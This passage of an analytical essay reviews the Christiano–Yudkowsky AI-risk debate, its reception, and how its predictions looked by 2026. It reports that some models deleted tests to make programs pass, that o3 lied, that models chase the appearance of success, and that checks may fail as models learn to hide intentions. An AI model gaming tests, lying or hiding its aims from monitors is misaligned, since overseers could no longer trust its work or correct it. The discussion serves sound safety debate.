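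But she thought Prosers were often overconfident in the other direction, though Christiano less than most. She also thought he had overlooked one of Yudkowsky's arguments about uncertainty. If engineers forget something important when designing a rocket, the mistake is much more likely to make it explode than to save fuel. A good future is a similarly narrow target, so the things people don't know should worry them.

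The argument is a good reason not to take comfort in ignorance. It is a weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster, because people can test many rocket parts before launch, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much similar testing is possible with AI.

Kosoy's last general complaint was that the reply and other Prosers' writing had a "missing mood", because they did not convey that civilisation was behaving insanely. As an analogy, she imagined a company that planned to set off a supernova near the solar system and promised to direct it away from Earth using a theory that nobody understood. The company's trials with nuclear weapons had gone well, except that it had accidentally burned some places. She thought people should stop advancing AI and pursue the theoretical work and safe experiments still available to them.

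Alyssa Vance had noticed the same lack of urgency in June 2022. Some readers liked the reply's calm, while others wanted more alarm. A reader could accept nearly all of Christiano's 27 disagreements and still agree with Kosoy on this point, since a 20 per cent risk of losing control of the future would justify a great deal of alarm.

### Yudkowsky's correction

Yudkowsky objected in the comments to the name "Poet", and to Kosoy's suggestion that he thought people could solve alignment on paper. He did not expect theory to work, and he did not expect people to succeed by adjusting systems weak enough to be safe and hoping that their good behaviour would last. His message to humanity was to "back off and augment", which meant making people more intelligent before they tried again. Kosoy thanked him and added a note to her review.

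Somebody asked how these more intelligent people would solve the problem. Yudkowsky said they could do it however they liked. He said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder".

Several readers found this unhelpful. One said that no science had ever required newcomers to work out its foundations for themselves, and that many twentieth-century physicists who could not have invented quantum mechanics did useful work once someone had explained it. Another defended Yudkowsky, saying he had already published over a million words about how to approach such problems. A third asked whether anybody had read them all and now understood his approach, given that Kosoy had misunderstood an important part of it after years at MIRI. The defender suggested Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and later co-author, but thought Yudkowsky's research ideas had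 spread less than one might have predicted ten years earlier.

The exchange supports Christiano's complaint that much of Yudkowsky's reasoning had never been written down where others could examine it. It also shows a difficulty with the reply, since Christiano was arguing against a position that even an experienced colleague could get wrong, and he had admitted he might be misreading parts of it.

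### Who used the reply afterwards

Jan Kulveit wrote a much shorter and warmer review. He thought most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano in 2022 on the points where the two men disagreed, and that this was mostly still true. He valued the reply as a clear reference point that had helped show what people in AI safety believed. He still occasionally mentioned it to people who had followed the debate on social media and thought it was between a single "safety" camp and a camp of optimists.

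By spring 2024, about forty posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had linked to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, counting cross-posts separately. These posts include research agendas, a survey of work on AI governance, exercises for people forming a view of the risk, and another list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin". The reply also appears in a guide for people who had finished an introductory AI safety course at the University of Michigan, and in the March 2024 strategy curriculum of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. Its place in a curriculum shows that it is useful for explaining the dispute, but a teacher who thought Christiano was wrong might assign it for that reason too.

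The reply was less suited to the wider argument that followed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The general public could read the book without knowing the forum, although Transformer's *Book Review*, which hoped it would wake people up to the danger, called it "a chore to read". Christiano had written for people who had just read the list, and Kosoy noticed that they sometimes needed the list beside them to follow him.

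### Who predicted better?

By 2026, people could compare both posts with several years of events. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reassessed Yudkowsky's list when GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 were recent models. Its author disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points, and at first wrote that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path "pretty precisely" and had cited those predictions against him.

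One commenter thought this described only Christiano, and that even his lead over Yudkowsky was not huge. The commenter recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The commenter had also spoken to him a few days earlier, and said he now gave only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff as he had defined it, in which world economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

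Christiano's definition concerns economic output, and a doubling over four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. If the commenter reported him correctly, he had come to think it more likely than not that the economy would skip this stage. That would bring him closer to Yudkowsky on speed, but not necessarily on continuity, because growth could rise smoothly from a few per cent a year to 100 per cent within four years. The lost bet is also awkward for him, because he had said in the reply that Yudkowsky would probably do slightly worse than he would at prediction, and this was one of the few questions on which both had taken a public position. However, a single bet is weak evidence of anyone's overall judgement.

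A second commenter denied that Christiano was alone, saying that they and several others had read his arguments at the time and agreed with them. In about 2018, this commenter had found it completely implausible that an AI would rewrite itself and race ahead within days or months, before anyone had seen anything comparable. They said that relying on their understanding of MIRI's writing would have led them to make bad predictions. Somebody else replied that Yudkowsky had deliberately left the speed open in a 2008 paper and had stressed the need to be ready for the fastest plausible case. The first commenter then withdrew the claim that it was only Christiano, but maintained that nobody had predicted events precisely.

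If that reading of the 2008 paper is right, slow progress so far does not refute Yudkowsky. But that reading also means the paper gave people little idea of what to expect, which is close to what Christiano meant when he called Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess.

### Has AI helped with research before becoming too dangerous?

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judged that experience so far favoured Christiano's gradual picture of AI progress. It said that developers were already using AI very heavily in AI research but had not seen the sharp gain in capability at which Yudkowsky expected many of the problems to appear.

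One critic of the post disputed that this use was heavy in the relevant sense, because people still had to supervise the work and the models were only beginning to try out ideas on their own without going in circles. The critic was therefore not surprised that there had been no sharp turn, and added that much better designs might exist and that an AI researcher might find one.

Both descriptions could be true. AI has become useful for some research without first causing a global catastrophe, as Christiano predicted, and this makes the most extreme version of sudden takeoff look wrong. But Kosoy's model also begins with a period in which AI helps in mundane ways, so AI's usefulness so far can't show what happens once it does the research without people. Outsiders also depend largely on AI companies for information about how much of the work their models do.

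It is harder to tell whether AI has helped alignment as much as it has helped capabilities. In a review, Kosoy shared a commenter's concern from 2022 that success is harder to define in alignment than in AI research. Companies are nevertheless counting on AI to help with alignment, as Christiano hoped. As one commenter understood Anthropic's plan, the company would apply every safety method it had and trust that this was good enough for the first model able to start improving itself. That model would then help invent alignment methods for its successors.

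The commenter thought the evidence was moving in the wrong direction, citing Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) and its latest report on alignment risk. In their reading, Anthropic could justify less confidence in its models' alignment than before, because its checks depended partly on the models being too weak to hide bad intentions, and this was becoming less certain as the models improved. If this is correct, AI is becoming harder to trust as it becomes a more capable assistant. However, this is a critic's interpretation of a company's reports about itself, and the retrospective's author had not read those reports, though they found the claim very possible.

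### Have developers learned from failures that were not critical?

Christiano argued that people could learn about alignment before the first dangerous system existed. Developers of language models have since had many smaller failures to study. Earlier models sometimes deleted a program's tests when asked to make the program pass them, and a commenter on the retrospective said that newer models did this less often. Others had criticised OpenAI's o3 for lying, and later models did better.

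The retrospective argues that developers could go on like this because they only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then take the next step. The methods that worked on GPT-3 do not have to work on GPT-5.4. This is Christiano's argument for continuous progress, applied to real models instead of hypothetical ones.

Critics answered that the corrections were fairly shallow. Several commenters said frontier models still tended to pursue the appearance of success. One thought developers had replaced a flattering Claude with a colder, more argumentative one, which was an improvement but did not show that they had the problem under control. The same person compared the developers to a householder who builds a wall to keep out a clever thief. The wall helps for a while, but the developers keep making the thief more intelligent, and eventually the thief may be able to hide the next trick until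 it has worked.

Readers also returned to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knew how to make an AI care about particular things in the world. One commenter saw the decline in deleted tests as evidence that developers could influence what an AI cares about, and thought the claim had been false even in 2022. Another replied that nobody knew what preferences current models had or how to choose them reliably, and the first commenter agreed. The retrospective's author decided to remove the section on this subject after conceding that it attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's.

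The evidence therefore supports Christiano's claim that people can learn from harmless failures, which the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument rules out. It is still unclear whether they are learning the right things. A model that has stopped deleting tests might have learned to aim for working programs, or it might have learned which kinds of cheating people notice, and its ordinary behaviour could look much the same in either case.

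### What happened to imitation?

In 2022 Christiano gave roughly even odds that training AI to imitate human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transformed the world. Language models have since become far more capable, but developers no longer rely on imitation alone and also reward models for completing tasks. In an interview quoted under the retrospective, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers had begun with simple tasks such as mathematics contests and moved on to programming and much else. He said they expected the model to generalise from a large variety of tasks, so they were not trying to teach every skill separately.

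Christiano's supporters can point out that models became quite capable by imitating people, and that developers have widened the training gradually. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that companies now rely on abilities spreading beyond the tasks they train on, without a comparable reason to expect good intentions to spread too. Kosoy's 2023 objection also looks stronger, since the most capable systems are no longer simple imitations of people. The question on which Christiano gave even odds is now hard to settle because developers combined the two methods.

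### Did the votes track accuracy?

Most of this evidence did not exist in June 2022, so the votes cast then could not have reflected it. Those votes also can't have measured which author was right, because readers gave nearly equal scores to two posts that contradicted each other. The annual review has the same limitation. Reviewers could consider whether a post's claims were accurate, but the final vote was about importance, and members ranked two of Yudkowsky's posts above the reply in which Christiano called him wildly overconfident.

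By 2026, the readers who found Christiano's picture of the near future more convincing had some evidence for their view. AI had improved through many visible steps, people had used it for research along the way, and developers had found and corrected nonfatal failures. Those who doubted there would be much time can cite Christiano's own reported change of mind.

None of this settles how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky expected people to fail when a system first became capable of killing everyone, while Christiano thought they would probably survive that moment. Both expect people to be alive until such a system exists, so surviving another year without one barely helps distinguish a 20 per cent risk from a 99 per cent one.
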